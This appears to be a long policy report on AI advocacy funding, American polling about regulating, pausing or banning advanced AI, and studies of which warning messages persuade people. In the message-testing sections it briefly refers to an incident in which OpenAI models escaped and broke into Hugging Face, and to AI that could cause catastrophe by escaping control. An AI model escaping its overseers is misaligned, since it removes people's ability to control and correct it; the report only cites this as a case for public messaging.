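Groups that want less money in politics don't see Anthropic as better than its opponents. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) groups it with OpenAI and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz as "Big AI", a small group of donors who had given more than $180 million to super PACs and similar organisations before the midterm elections. That total accurately measures the industry's wealth, but it combines donations from people who were trying to defeat each other. *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (Bond and McDaniel, 2026), written for NPR, describes the same spending as a contest between rival visions within the industry. Neither description helps a campaign that wants voters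 to see the campaign as their own.

These reactions come from journalists and campaigners, so they don't show how many voters noticed or cared. Few people read election filings. The connection probably does the most damage to groups that present themselves as neutral, such as research institutes and evaluators, because a reader who discovers it feels misled. Sacks questioned METR's independence in the same message where he told the companies to slow down. The damage is smaller for a political committee that openly names its donors.

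Donors can also shape a movement without giving anyone instructions. Amodei thinks a pause is undesirable, but Public First campaigns for safeguards, so it can take his money without changing its aims. A group that campaigns for a pause is unlikely to receive such a gift. Over several years, groups whose views suit wealthy AI employees will hire more staff and buy more advertising than other groups, even if everyone is sincere. The commentator Anton Leicht expects the problem to grow once the AI companies' stock market listings create many new millionaires. He has urged the movement to diversify its funding and tolerate more unusual groups before that happens.

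Campaigners give up less by accepting a company's praise, but that praise can also make a proposal look suspicious. In July, Hassabis called for a US-led body to screen advanced models, modelled on the organisation through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves under federal supervision. Altman, Elon Musk and Anthropic's Jack Clark all praised the idea. A campaigner who distrusts them may take this as a sign that the body would be weak. That suspicion is a reason to read the proposal closely. It is a poor reason to oppose it, because if campaigners rejected every rule that an AI company endorsed, a company could get rid of any rule it disliked by endorsing it.

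## Whether people want AI regulated, slowed or stopped

Dario Amodei wants a law that would let governments slow AI, David Sacks would leave restraint to the courts and the market, and MIRI wants a worldwide halt. Each plan needs voters who will support or at least tolerate it. Most Americans support almost any restriction that pollsters propose, including some drastic ones, but they prefer the milder ones when they have to choose.

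### From disclosure to a ban

The mildest rules make an organisation disclose when it uses AI. Liability and compulsory testing go further, and they differ mainly in timing. Under liability, a government acts only after a product has harmed consumers, whereas testing lets it intervene beforehand. The Program for Public Consultation (2024) at the University of Maryland explained this difference to people before asking for their views, and called intervening beforehand a "preventative approach". A slowdown, a pause and a ban on superintelligence are more severe because they limit development itself.

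No single recent poll covers this whole range, so the table below combines several. Anthropic's survey from late 2025, the Rutgers survey from the summer of 2026 and Quinnipiac's September poll have already appeared. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for restrictions, surveyed 2,000 adults in September and October 2025 and gives the main figures in *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June survey of 1,007 likely voters. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* describes a survey of 1,509 adults from the summer of 2025. The question about a ban comes from an older survey of 1,099 adults, conducted between May and July 2023 and analysed in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025).

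| Measure | Pollster | What people responded to | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Rutgers University | Rules such as making schools disclose when AI evaluates students | Fewer than 6% disagreed |
| Liability | Anthropic | Making AI companies "legally liable for harm", on a list from which people chose three measures | 47% chose it |
| Independent standards | Quinnipiac University Poll | Independent safety standards for AI companies | 86% in favour |
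| Testing | Future of Life Institute | Regulation "like pharmaceuticals with extensive testing before deployment" | About 73% in favour |
| Off switch | AI Policy Institute | A guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems | 86% in favour |
| Slowdown | Future of Life Institute | "Slow, heavily regulated" development | 73% in favour |
| Pause | Verasight | A "temporary pause on developing AI systems that can outperform humans at most tasks", to last until regulation is stronger | 67% in favour, 16% opposed, 17% not sure |
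| Pause | Future of Life Institute | An "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe | 64% in favour |
| Ban | Bullock and colleagues | "Banning the development of artificial general intelligence that is smarter than humans" | Average of 4.66 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 |

An average of 4.66 is slightly above the scale's midpoint of 4, in the direction of supporting a ban. In another paper on the same survey series, Jacy Reese Anthis, Janet Pauketat and colleagues reported 63% support for a ban on smarter-than-human AI.

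Support falls only slightly as the measures get more severe. The 47% for liability is out of line with the other figures only because people could choose just three measures, while the other questions let them approve of each idea separately. Differences of a few points between rows mean very little, because most of these surveys used online panels and each pollster worded its questions differently.

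People who approve of the same measure may also have different things in mind. MIRI's off switch is a set of laws and technical controls, while a voter who wants a guaranteed off switch may be picturing a red button in a data center. A campaigner could cite the 86% figure as support for MIRI's version, but most of those voters have probably never considered it.

General approval of regulation also tends to shrink when pollsters ask about specifics. In Anthropic's survey, 71% said the government should be involved in developing and regulating AI, including 79% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans. Anthropic then asked how large the government's role should be in each of eight areas. A majority wanted more than a minimal role only in privacy (56%) and child safety (52%). Liability for harm came close, at 49%.

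Most Americans seem to think their government is not doing enough to regulate AI. In the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), 74% said this in March, up from 69% a year earlier.

### Why 64% say "too fast" and 27% choose slowing down

The best recent measure of opinion on the pace of AI is a poll by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the polling organisation NORC. It interviewed 2,140 adults from a probability panel between 24 and 28 September 2026. According to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow. In Anthropic's survey, only 27% chose slowing development for safety as one of the three things that would best ensure AI serves humanity. More chose liability (47%), putting safety before growth (44%) and independent watchdogs with real power (29%).

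The difference between the two surveys comes mostly from their questions. AP-NORC asked for a judgment about AI, while Anthropic made people choose between remedies. A change in opinion between the surveys explains less of the difference. Anthropic finished its interviews in December 2025, months before the break-in at Hugging Face, but Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) already put the share at 63% in February.

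The 27% who chose slowing down from Anthropic's list see it as one of the best remedies, but the figure doesn't show that the other 73% oppose it, because respondents could pick only three options. For example, a librarian who thinks AI is developing much too fast would be counted in AP-NORC's 64%. If she picked liability, safety before growth and watchdogs from Anthropic's list, she wouldn't be counted in the 27%, even if she would gladly have picked slowing down as a fourth.

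Some of the other remedies might also slow AI down. A company that really put safety before growth, as 44% wanted, would sometimes have to delay a model. Between 44% and 71% chose either that remedy or slowing down, depending on how many of the 27% who chose slowing down also chose safety before growth. The top of that range is higher than the AP-NORC figure.

People can think AI is moving too fast without wanting anyone to slow it down. A teacher who says so may mean that her school has no policy on chatbots yet, and faster rules would solve that problem as well as slower AI would. With other poll wordings, agreeing doesn't imply a complaint. In March, 51% told the Quinnipiac University Poll that AI was developing faster than they had expected, which someone delighted by new medical research could also have said.

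The answers a poll offers also affect its results. Pew let people say they were not sure, and 16% did. Another 19% called the pace about right and 2% too slow. AP-NORC's published results show almost nobody without an opinion, and its figures were eight points higher than Pew's for "about right" and six points higher for "too slow". Together, those 14 points nearly match the 16% who were unsure in Pew's poll. A plausible explanation is that people with no firm view chose one of the two answers that don't express alarm, although the polls were seven months apart.

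The near-identical shares for "too fast" suggest that the alarm of September 2026 did little to change this judgment. The judgment is not new, either. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reports a July 2023 YouGov survey in which 72% wanted to slow AI development down and 8% wanted to speed it up. Campaigners for a slowdown have had majority support for three years, during which AI companies sped up.

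Democrats and Republicans probably agree less than they used to. When the research group Rethink Priorities polled Americans about a pause in April 2023, it found no difference in support by party. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow 2026) reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans held that view in an AP-NORC poll. People who think AI is developing too fast don't necessarily support a pause, but a 22-point gap would be surprising if party still made no difference. Even so, most Republicans said AI is developing too fast, although President Trump opposes slowing down.

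Polls disagree about how views of AI vary with age. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* reports a YouGov poll from May 2026 in which 71% of all adults, and 79% of those aged 65 and over, said AI was moving too fast. AP-NORC found more concern among people under 30 than among those over 60. AP-NORC's result deserves more weight because it drew its panel at random and asked more recently.

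### How the wording changes the answer

Rethink Priorities ran its 2023 poll partly to check how much an earlier result depended on wording. After the Future of Life Institute published its open letter calling for a pause that March, YouGov had asked about the pause in three ways. Support ranged from 58% to 61%, and opposition from 19% to 23%. One version mentioned that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter. Such details can create a demand effect, in which people give the answer they think the pollster wants.

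Rethink Priorities' question stated that "some" technology leaders had signed, and briefly gave the opposing view of other technology leaders. It surveyed 2,444 adults through Prolific and adjusted the results to match the population. Support was 51%, opposition was 25%, and most of the rest were neutral. The more balanced question seems to have reduced support for the pause by seven to ten points, but supporters still outnumbered opponents two to one.

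The wording may not have caused the whole drop. One of YouGov's three versions also included an opposing view, and 60% were still in favour. The two organisations also recruited people differently, which might make a large difference even when questions are worded similarly. When Rethink Priorities asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medicines, 70% said yes. Monmouth University had asked almost the same question in January 2023 and got 55%. That 15-point gap is larger than the drop between the differently worded questions, though news about AI in the months between the Monmouth and Rethink Priorities polls may explain part of it.

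Without a randomised test of the two wordings, comparisons between polls are only suggestive.

The survey that Bullock and colleagues used offers a different check, because it put one idea to people in opposite forms. The statement "I support government regulation that slows down AI development" averaged 4.90 out of 7, and the version that began "I oppose" averaged 3.40. A consistent person's two scores would add up to 8, so 3.40 for opposing is equivalent to 4.60 for supporting, which is below the 4.90 measured directly. Some people apparently agreed with both statements. This habit of agreeing with whatever a survey says is called acquiescence.

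If acquiescence raised both averages equally, it added (4.90 − 4.60)/2 = 0.15 points to each, and the corrected score for slowing AI down is 4.75. The three statements about bans had no opposite versions, but taking the same 0.15 points off the score for a ban on smarter-than-human AI gives 4.51, which is still on the side of the ban. Acquiescence exaggerates support for restrictions a little, but doesn't account for most of that support.

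People in the same survey rated mild and severe measures similarly when they rated each alone. Slowing AI down averaged 4.79 across three statements, and banning advanced AI averaged 4.71, even though one of the three ban statements called for a worldwide ban on data centers large enough to train AI smarter than humans. Bullock and colleagues used separate ratings to capture mixed preferences, and this worked, since people who liked one kind of restriction generally liked the other.

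The similar scores may mean that Americans want a ban almost as much as a slowdown. They may also mean that many people had not thought much about either and were expressing general unease. Rethink Priorities worried that questions like these produce "pseudo-opinions", views people make up on the spot. In a classic study from the late 1970s, researchers asked Cincinnati residents about repealing a fictitious law, the Public Affairs Act of 1975, and about a third gave an opinion.

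When voters have to compare a ban with something milder, they prefer the milder option. The AI Policy Institute found that likely voters favoured mandatory safety standards over both a ban and a hands-off approach. In CBS News's September poll, Americans preferred slowing AI to stopping it. These two polls and Anthropic's ranking used different methods, but all three found that most people would choose to control AI rather than stop it. Majorities do tell pollsters they support a pause or a ban, but a campaign shouldn't expect to keep all of that support once opponents offer voters a compromise.

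### China, cures and costs

Opponents of a slowdown usually cite competition with China or delays to medical treatments, and rarely defend speed for its own sake. A poll that leaves out these objections measures support for a slowdown before respondents hear the case against it.

Some pollsters have asked people to choose between safety and progress in general. In the 2025 Axios Harris poll reported in The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI*, 77% said companies should get AI right even if progress was slower, and 23% preferred rapid advances. The wording favored caution, because the faster option meant rushing and risking mistakes. A question in the Rutgers University survey was fairer, since it gave a reason for each side. In that survey, 59% chose strict regulation because of AI's potential risks, and 25% chose minimal regulation to promote innovation. The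 majority for restriction was still clear, but 18 points smaller than in the Axios Harris poll.

Gallup stated the trade-off more directly in a 2025 survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that wants the United States to stay ahead of China. About 80% of respondents wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result, while 9% preferred faster development with fewer rules. The result is more convincing because the sponsor is unlikely to have wanted it.

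Mentioning a race with other countries doesn't seem to reverse opinion either. In a 2024 poll for the AI Policy Institute that *TIME* reported, 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred a careful, controlled approach over moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. But the careful option also promised to keep dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries. People who chose it could feel they were defending the country, so they didn't really have to accept falling behind.

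AP-NORC asked how important several goals should be in the government's approach to AI. According to Fortune, about 80% rated keeping AI under human control as extremely or very important, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Roughly half said so of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. If 48% rated competition with China highly, then at least 28% of adults (80 + 48 − 100) rated both it and human control highly. Arguments about China are aimed at these people, who didn't have to say which goal they would give up.

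Most pause questions don't say whether other countries would slow down too, so one respondent may imagine a worldwide agreement while another imagines the United States stopping alone. When Fox News asked 1,002 registered voters in May 2026 whether the country should work with others on regulating AI, 51% wanted to coordinate and 49% preferred to act independently. Six in ten Democrats wanted to coordinate, while six in ten Republicans preferred to act independently. The worldwide halt that MIRI seeks would need a treaty. Given that split, the 67% who favoured a pause in Verasight's poll must include many people who would dislike the kind of agreement that could make a pause last.

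The possible loss of cures is a harder test of support for a pause, because curing disease is what Americans most want from AI. Verasight found that 67% supported a pause, and 48% in Anthropic's survey put cures among their top three hopes for AI. Combining the two figures gives a rough minimum overlap of 67 + 48 − 100 = 15%, so at least one adult in seven probably holds both views. Some of them may assume that medical AI would continue during a pause, which the wording "systems that can outperform humans at most tasks" allows.

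None of the pause questions in the table mentions a delayed treatment, a higher price or a job that depends on AI. A pollster could mention one of these to a random half of a sample, for example by asking whether people would still support a two-year pause if it delayed a new cancer drug by a year. Support would presumably fall, but nobody knows by how much.

Rethink Priorities found that people who clearly expected AI to do more good than harm were especially likely to oppose the 2023 pause. Opponents might therefore weaken support for a pause by persuading the public to expect more good from AI. But the correlation doesn't show that changing someone's expectations would change their view of a pause, and Americans' expectations have mostly been getting worse.

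Higher costs could affect opinion in either direction. Safety testing might make AI products more expensive, but someone who blames data centers for a rising electricity bill might expect to save money if construction slowed.

### Distrust of companies and of government

Americans agree much less about who should enforce any binding restrictions on AI. A Fox News poll in December 2025 found that voters wanted to go slowly on AI but were divided over who should oversee it. Men and voters over 65 tended to prefer Congress, while women and younger voters tended to prefer that the industry monitor itself. Respondents to the Future of Life Institute survey chose international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations over technology companies to decide how the most advanced AI should develop.

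Labow reports that 39% of respondents in the AP-NORC poll trusted neither party to do a good job on AI, and that the Democratic Party led the Republican Party by only 23% to 21%. State governments may be an easier choice. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, reports in a digest of polls (2026) that nearly three in five likely voters, including half of Republicans, opposed a "moratorium" on state regulation of AI. In that debate, the word means stopping states from passing laws on AI, so a campaigner who uses it for a pause in AI development could easily confuse people.

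People who distrust AI companies tend to support restrictions on AI more, while people who distrust government tend to support them less. Bullock and colleagues estimated how support varied with each kind of trust, allowing for people's trust in AI itself, their demographic traits and how often they came across AI. An increase of one standard deviation (a measure of how far people typically are from the average) in trust in government went with 0.23 standard deviations more support for slowing AI down. The same increase in trust in AI companies went with 0.27 standard deviations less support.

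Someone who is one standard deviation below average on both kinds of trust would therefore differ from the average person by only +0.04 (−0.23 + 0.27). For bans, the figures were 0.20 for government and −0.11 for companies, so the same person would be slightly less supportive than average (−0.20 + 0.11 = −0.09). People who distrust both don't necessarily support a slowdown, since they may see the companies as dangerous but also expect the government to handle it badly.

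Bullock and colleagues then accounted for how risky people thought AI was. Perceived risk had by far the strongest connection with support, at 0.49 for slowing down and 0.59 for bans. Trust in companies still had a modest connection with support for slowing down (−0.14) but no clear connection with support for bans. So a campaign that only persuades people to distrust OpenAI may win support for regulation without winning much for a ban, which seems to depend more on fear of the technology.

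These are correlations from a single survey in 2023, and people who already want a ban may rate the risks higher to fit that view. The measure of trust in government is also imperfect, because two of its three questions were about whether governments have the power to regulate AI, which a person could believe without trusting them.

### What each demand asks people to give up

Campaigners can look for demands that suit the many people who distrust AI companies but want what they promise to build. In its May 2026 poll, CBS News (2026) found that 78% thought AI companies were seeking more power and 71% thought they were seeking scientific and medical advances, so at least 49% (78 + 71 − 100) must have thought both.

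Disclosure, liability, independent standards and testing suit these people well, because the burden falls mostly on the companies and customers can keep using their chatbots. Even the heaviest users can agree to them. In Anthropic's survey, 74% of people who used AI every day both at work and at home wanted the government involved, slightly more than among the public as a whole. The same users were much less likely to say that anyone should slow or stop AI. They also trusted AI companies more than the public did, which may partly explain their reluctance.

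Liability is the easiest of these demands to defend, since it was the top choice in Anthropic's survey and even Sacks accepts it. But it is one of the least useful for preventing extinction. Independent standards and testing are nearly as easy to explain and could do more to prevent it if they also cover unreleased models.

A slowdown would delay improvements that people haven't seen yet. That may matter little to someone who thinks today's chatbots are good enough, but a lot to someone with an incurable illness. A pause would mean a longer delay, although most versions that pollsters test would end once regulation was stronger or developers had shown that the technology was safe. People can accept a pause on those terms without giving up hope of a cure. They may not realise how long it could last. According to Evan Hubinger, even Anthropic has no plan yet for making superintelligence safe.

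Supporting an outright ban on superintelligence is a smaller sacrifice for people who expect specialised tools to find the same cures. Pollsters would learn more about real support for a ban if they asked about that expectation before asking whether people favour one.

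## Which messages and messengers change minds

Most Americans already tell pollsters that they want AI regulated, so campaigners need to know which messages would strengthen that support or lead people to act on it. Some researchers have tested messages by asking people which one they preferred, others by asking how dangerous they thought AI was before and after hearing an argument, and others by asking about support for a law. A person may find a message moving and come to see AI as more dangerous, yet still not sign a petition.

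### The MaxDiff test

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans to find which messages would make them most likely to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting their representative. The researchers wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. They recruited respondents from five online panels and weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and 2024 vote.

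The method, maximum difference scaling or MaxDiff, makes people choose. Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the messages at random and asked for the most and the least compelling. Every person therefore filled 15 × 4 = 60 slots, which makes 63,780 slots in all and about 3,540 appearances for each message. A simple way to score a message is:

score = (times chosen as most compelling − times chosen as least compelling) / times shown

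A score of zero means that people picked the message as best and worst equally often.

Messages about jobs scored highest on average, with those about children also near the top. The three messages about children had the most consistent scores, so exact wording seemed to matter least for that topic. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, mostly among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Messages about mental health would have averaged about zero without one unpopular message, in which a person says AI was a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real.

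Existential risk scored lowest of the six themes. Trippenbach and colleagues write in their abstract that this was true "across all demographics", but in their own breakdown it came last or second to last in most groups, and fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

Each message appeared so many times that chance is unlikely to explain a large gap between themes. But each theme's average comes from only three messages, and one bad sentence can pull it down a lot, as the therapist message shows. The test also took place nine months before the break-in at Hugging Face gave campaigners a real example.

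Seismic and its partners also had a stake in the result, since the same paper argues for a strategy of leading with present harms. An organisation without such a stake could repeat the test cheaply.

### Why a low rank doesn't mean failure

MaxDiff ranks messages against each other. In each question, respondents pick one "most" and one "least", so if some messages score above zero, others must score below it, even if all 18 would persuade people.

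Because the researchers had no control group that saw no message, they can't tell whether the message that finished last worked less well than the others or whether none of the messages worked. Suppose that 2 in 100 people would contact their representative without seeing any message, 6 would after a message about extinction, and 8 would after one about jobs. The extinction message could finish last even though it tripled the number of people who act.

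An average score can also hide a keen minority. Suppose two messages each appear 1,000 times. People choose the first as most compelling 300 times and least compelling 400 times, for a score of −0.1. They choose the second as most compelling 200 times and least compelling 100 times, for a score of +0.1. The second is a better choice for a television advertisement because it puts off fewer people. A group looking for volunteers might prefer the first because more people found it the most compelling.

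People are also poor judges of what would make them act. In Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups, participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics. They often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. A worker may therefore choose the jobs message as the most compelling and then retrain instead of writing to Congress.

### Extinction warnings can change beliefs

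A randomised experiment with a control group gives better evidence on whether a warning persuades people. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk* describes how Johanna, an Oxford master's student, ran such an experiment on extinction messages with 1,200 Americans. Johanna assigned participants to a control group or to one of three articles. All three articles described how future AI could cause catastrophe, through misuse or by escaping control. One focused on the risks, one stressed promising efforts to reduce them, and one moved from fear to hope.

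The frightening article raised people's estimates of the risk the most. On a seven-point scale, 9% of its readers called the risk from AI "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group. If the four groups were equal in size, that is about 27 people compared with 6. Its readers were also a third as likely as the control group to call the risk "extremely low". Hoes and Gilardi's headlines also made people more likely to think that AI could cause existential harm, so two separate teams have found that such warnings can make people see AI as more dangerous.

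The results for policy were more mixed. All three articles increased support for a federal agency that would regulate AI as the FDA regulates medicines. The hopeful article increased it slightly more than the others, but the differences were small enough that they could be due to chance. Johanna attributes the hopeful article's result partly to its credibility and partly to its readers' greater confidence that regulation would work. The frightening article had the strongest effect on support for a six-month pause.

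These explanations are less certain than the effects. The study randomly assigned the articles, but not how frightened readers felt or how much they believed what they read, and people who already wanted a pause may have been readier to feel afraid. Each tone was represented by a single article, so other differences between the articles could have mattered. The student warns that the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses. It also had no article about jobs or children, so it shows that an extinction warning can change people's views, but not whether it does so more than other warnings.

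A smaller pilot study seems to show much larger effects. Wilson, in *Effective AI Outreach*, gave 100 Americans one of four short texts and asked whether it had changed their concern about catastrophic risks. After about three minutes, 79% said they were more concerned and 2% said they were less concerned. A story about humans gradually losing control of AI had the highest average increase, at 1.88 on a scale from −1 to 3, and an explanation of how AI pursues goals too literally had the lowest, at 1.24. But the differences between the texts were not statistically significant (p = 0.18), with only about 25 readers per text.

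Wilson asked people to report any change in their own views instead of measuring those views before and after, so it's likely that some gave the answer they thought Wilson wanted. The study had no control group, and 20 of the participants were friends and family.

### How little an argument moves people

The research group AI Impacts found much smaller changes in four informal polls of about 570 Americans in total, described in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. Participants gave a numerical estimate of the chance that very advanced AI would make humanity extinct or take away most of its power, read one of eleven arguments, and then gave a new estimate.

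In the first poll, each argument came with a list of counterarguments. Afterwards, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 left them unchanged. If people were equally likely to raise or lower their estimates, a split at least this lopsided would occur only about 1% of the time. Many of those who lowered their estimates had called the argument fairly compelling.

When the researchers then removed the counterarguments, 20% of the 500 people in the main poll raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% didn't change them. On average, the estimates rose by about 1.3%. Roughly 100 people moved up and 75 moved down, and a gap that large could arise by chance about 6% of the time. So the evidence that counterarguments lower people's estimates is somewhat stronger than the evidence that arguments raise them, although the polls differed in other ways and people weren't randomly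 assigned to them.

One of the eleven arguments was a decoy. It was introduced as a reason to think AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute a lot to making music. It was the third worst at raising estimates, yet people rated it the third most compelling. How compelling people call an argument seems to be a poor guide to whether it has changed their minds, which is another reason to be careful with MaxDiff scores.

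The answer format also affected the results. People gave lower estimates when they chose from ranges on buttons than when they typed a number, perhaps because the buttons included "less than 1%". They also changed their answers more often with a slider, because it is hard to select the same number twice. Given these effects, an average change of 1.3% is too small to base a campaign on.

Counterarguments are a serious problem for campaigners because audiences will eventually hear them, from David Sacks if not from others. A commenter on the AI Impacts post suggested following each counterargument with a reply, which might cancel its effect. None of the four polls tested this.

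### An hour at Harvard

A longer event had a larger effect on people who already cared about the subject. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares of MIRI spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that models trained on human writing might understand human values better. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

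Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, matched the answers of 89 people who completed surveys before and after the event. Their average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies developed AI largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose more, from 50% to 70%, but participants chose from seven ranges, so it could move only by a whole range at a time. A third of participants raised their estimates, 61% kept them and 7% lowered them.

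| Earlier knowledge of the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The remaining participant knew nothing about the arguments beforehand. Newcomers' views shifted the most, which is encouraging for campaigners because most of the public are newcomers. The fall among self-described experts means very little because it is based on only two people.

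The audience was highly unusual. Even the newcomers had chosen to attend a talk with "Everyone Dies" in its title, and before the event 93% of the audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In earlier surveys using the same wording, 70% of American voters agreed in 2023 and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed in 2024.

The study had no control group, and people may have felt some pressure to give the answer the speaker wanted, even anonymously. About 180 people came, and 40 answered only the first survey. If those who left early were unimpressed, the average change among the 89 who answered both would be too high. Soares was both the speaker and a co-author of the study, though he and Kestin list most of these problems themselves.

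At the event, unlike in the AI Impacts polls, counterarguments didn't reverse the effect, perhaps because Soares could answer the ones Kestin raised. That would fit the commenter's suggestion, but the event's length or its audience could explain the result equally well.

### Warnings about jobs

A randomised experiment from March 2024 found little sign that warnings about AI job losses change what people want from government, even if jobs are the most compelling theme. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang assigned 2,440 American adults to a control group or to receive a forecast that AI would cause job losses starting in 2026, 2030 or 2060, according to UC Merced (2025) and ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears*.

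UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* reports that nearer dates made people slightly more anxious about losing their own jobs. The dates did not meaningfully change people's views on when the losses would happen, or their support for retraining workers or paying everyone a basic income.

Menon and Zhang's experiment shows that an issue can worry people without changing their politics. That matches the Seismic focus groups, where people treated the threat to their jobs as a personal problem. The experiment doesn't refute the MaxDiff result, because Menon and Zhang asked about help for people who lose their jobs, not about restrictions on AI companies, and someone might want OpenAI regulated without wanting a basic income. Their participants also answered in early 2024, before much of the public had seen chatbots do office work.

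The evidence on messages about present harms and extinction therefore has similar gaps. Randomised tests have found that warnings about either can increase worry. The MaxDiff result for jobs measures preference, and the best experiment found no effect on support for policy. Extinction messages did poorly in MaxDiff, but an experiment found that they increased support for regulation and a pause.

### A message in four steps

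Campaigners may not have to choose between the two subjects, because a message can move from one to the other. Researchers can find out where such a message loses people by running a dial test, in which focus group participants turn a dial as they listen to show which sentences they like or dislike.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of groups, on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August. They covered conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. The research firm recommends a message in this order:

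1. Current problems, including jobs, data centers, harm to children, loss of privacy and the feeling that AI is dehumanising.
2. An emerging problem, which is the OpenAI models' escape and the break-in at Hugging Face.
3. Future problems, such as people using AI to cause a catastrophe or control others, and AI threatening humans by itself.
4. Government action, including tests for dangerous capabilities, compulsory reports of incidents, a "kill switch", stronger export controls on chips, state safety laws if Congress does nothing, and more say for citizens over data centers.

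The second step was a late addition. The July script supported its warnings about catastrophe with similar ones from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of what had happened at Hugging Face, and reports "a sizable persuasive effect". Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. They compared it to films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *The Terminator*.

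Engagious also changed other parts of the script between July and August, so comparing the two rounds can't isolate the effect of a single change. It replaced the claim that AI makes people stupider, which AI users didn't believe about themselves, with the word "dehumanizing", and it admitted that the risks sound like science fiction. Any of these changes could have made the whole message more believable. News coverage between the rounds is a less likely explanation, because most participants hadn't heard about Hugging Face.

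The samples were probably small, since a focus group usually has about ten people. Engagious doesn't say how many people took part or who commissioned the work, so readers can't judge how far chance or a client's hopes affected the findings. It also doesn't publish the dial scores. The tests are better for generating ideas than for estimating how many voters a message would persuade.

In July, participants supported all six government measures whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. This is evidence against the view that the public must fear extinction before it will accept regulation, so the third step may be unnecessary for winning support for testing or incident reports. MIRI could reply that a worldwide halt is a much larger request, which Engagious did not test.

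Conservatives accepted specific measures more readily than "more regulation" in general. Some conservative men worried that nothing would restrain China if the United States restrained itself, and most of them supported a binding international agreement. Liberals liked the measures but doubted that anyone would enforce them. One woman asked who was regulating the regulators. An opposing script that promised longer lives, more food and endlessly patient tutors did badly with everyone.

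A much larger British test also found that the remedy matters. *UK Compass* reports on a December 2025 survey by Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights, with an effective sample of 2,774 adults. Respondents rated the persuasiveness of five policy messages from moment to moment, on a scale from 0 to 100. The most successful messages named the person or organisation responsible, a tangible consequence and a clear remedy. Hopeful messages with no named actor or concrete plan did well at first but "collapsed on reflection" and divided people by party.

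That drop matters because it happened within a single survey. A message that people like for only a few minutes will not help a campaign that has to wait months for a vote. The drop also suggests that dial scores alone are a poor guide, since they record the first reaction.

In a separate comparison, the British researchers found that only one of the frames they tested, regulation as a way to rein in billionaires, appealed to both Green voters and supporters of Reform UK, a right-wing populist party. This is what Alex McCoy of Humans First would expect. But the result is about regulation in general, and people who want billionaires restrained may have no opinion on superintelligence.

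Personal stories can leave out who is responsible and what would help. *The As-If Machine* (2026) describes experiments in which people wrote with an AI model about how a distant policy risk, though not AI risk, might affect their own lives. The stories made the consequences concrete but sometimes left institutions and policy causes vague. A campaign about a bereaved family could have the same problem if it never explains which law might have helped.

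### Who should deliver the warning

In polls about AI, Americans report high trust in scientists and low trust in executives. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) found that people trusted independent scientists the most. In the Future of Life Institute survey, the sources people trusted for guidance on AI safety included university researchers, international bodies, researchers at non-profits and independent technology journalists, though one in five people trusted nobody.

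The word "independent" may matter a great deal. A study by the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that Americans trusted AI scientists less than climate scientists or scientists in general, according to ScienceBlog's *Americans Trust AI Scientists Less Than Climate Experts*. The main reason was that people worried AI scientists' research was producing dangerous unintended consequences. A scientist who warns about those consequences might escape some of this distrust, though the study didn't test that.

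Trust in a person doesn't necessarily make their message more persuasive. The best test of this is *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025), a randomised experiment that assigned 2,142 Americans to a control group or to one of four short texts. Each text was either positive, about AI saving energy, or negative, about AI's huge energy consumption, and came from either a scientist or a journalist reporting scientists' findings.

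Participants rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to 100. The table shows how far each text moved the average rating from the control group's.

| | From a scientist | From a journalist |
|---|---|---|
| Positive text | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| Negative text | −28.4 | −30.4 |

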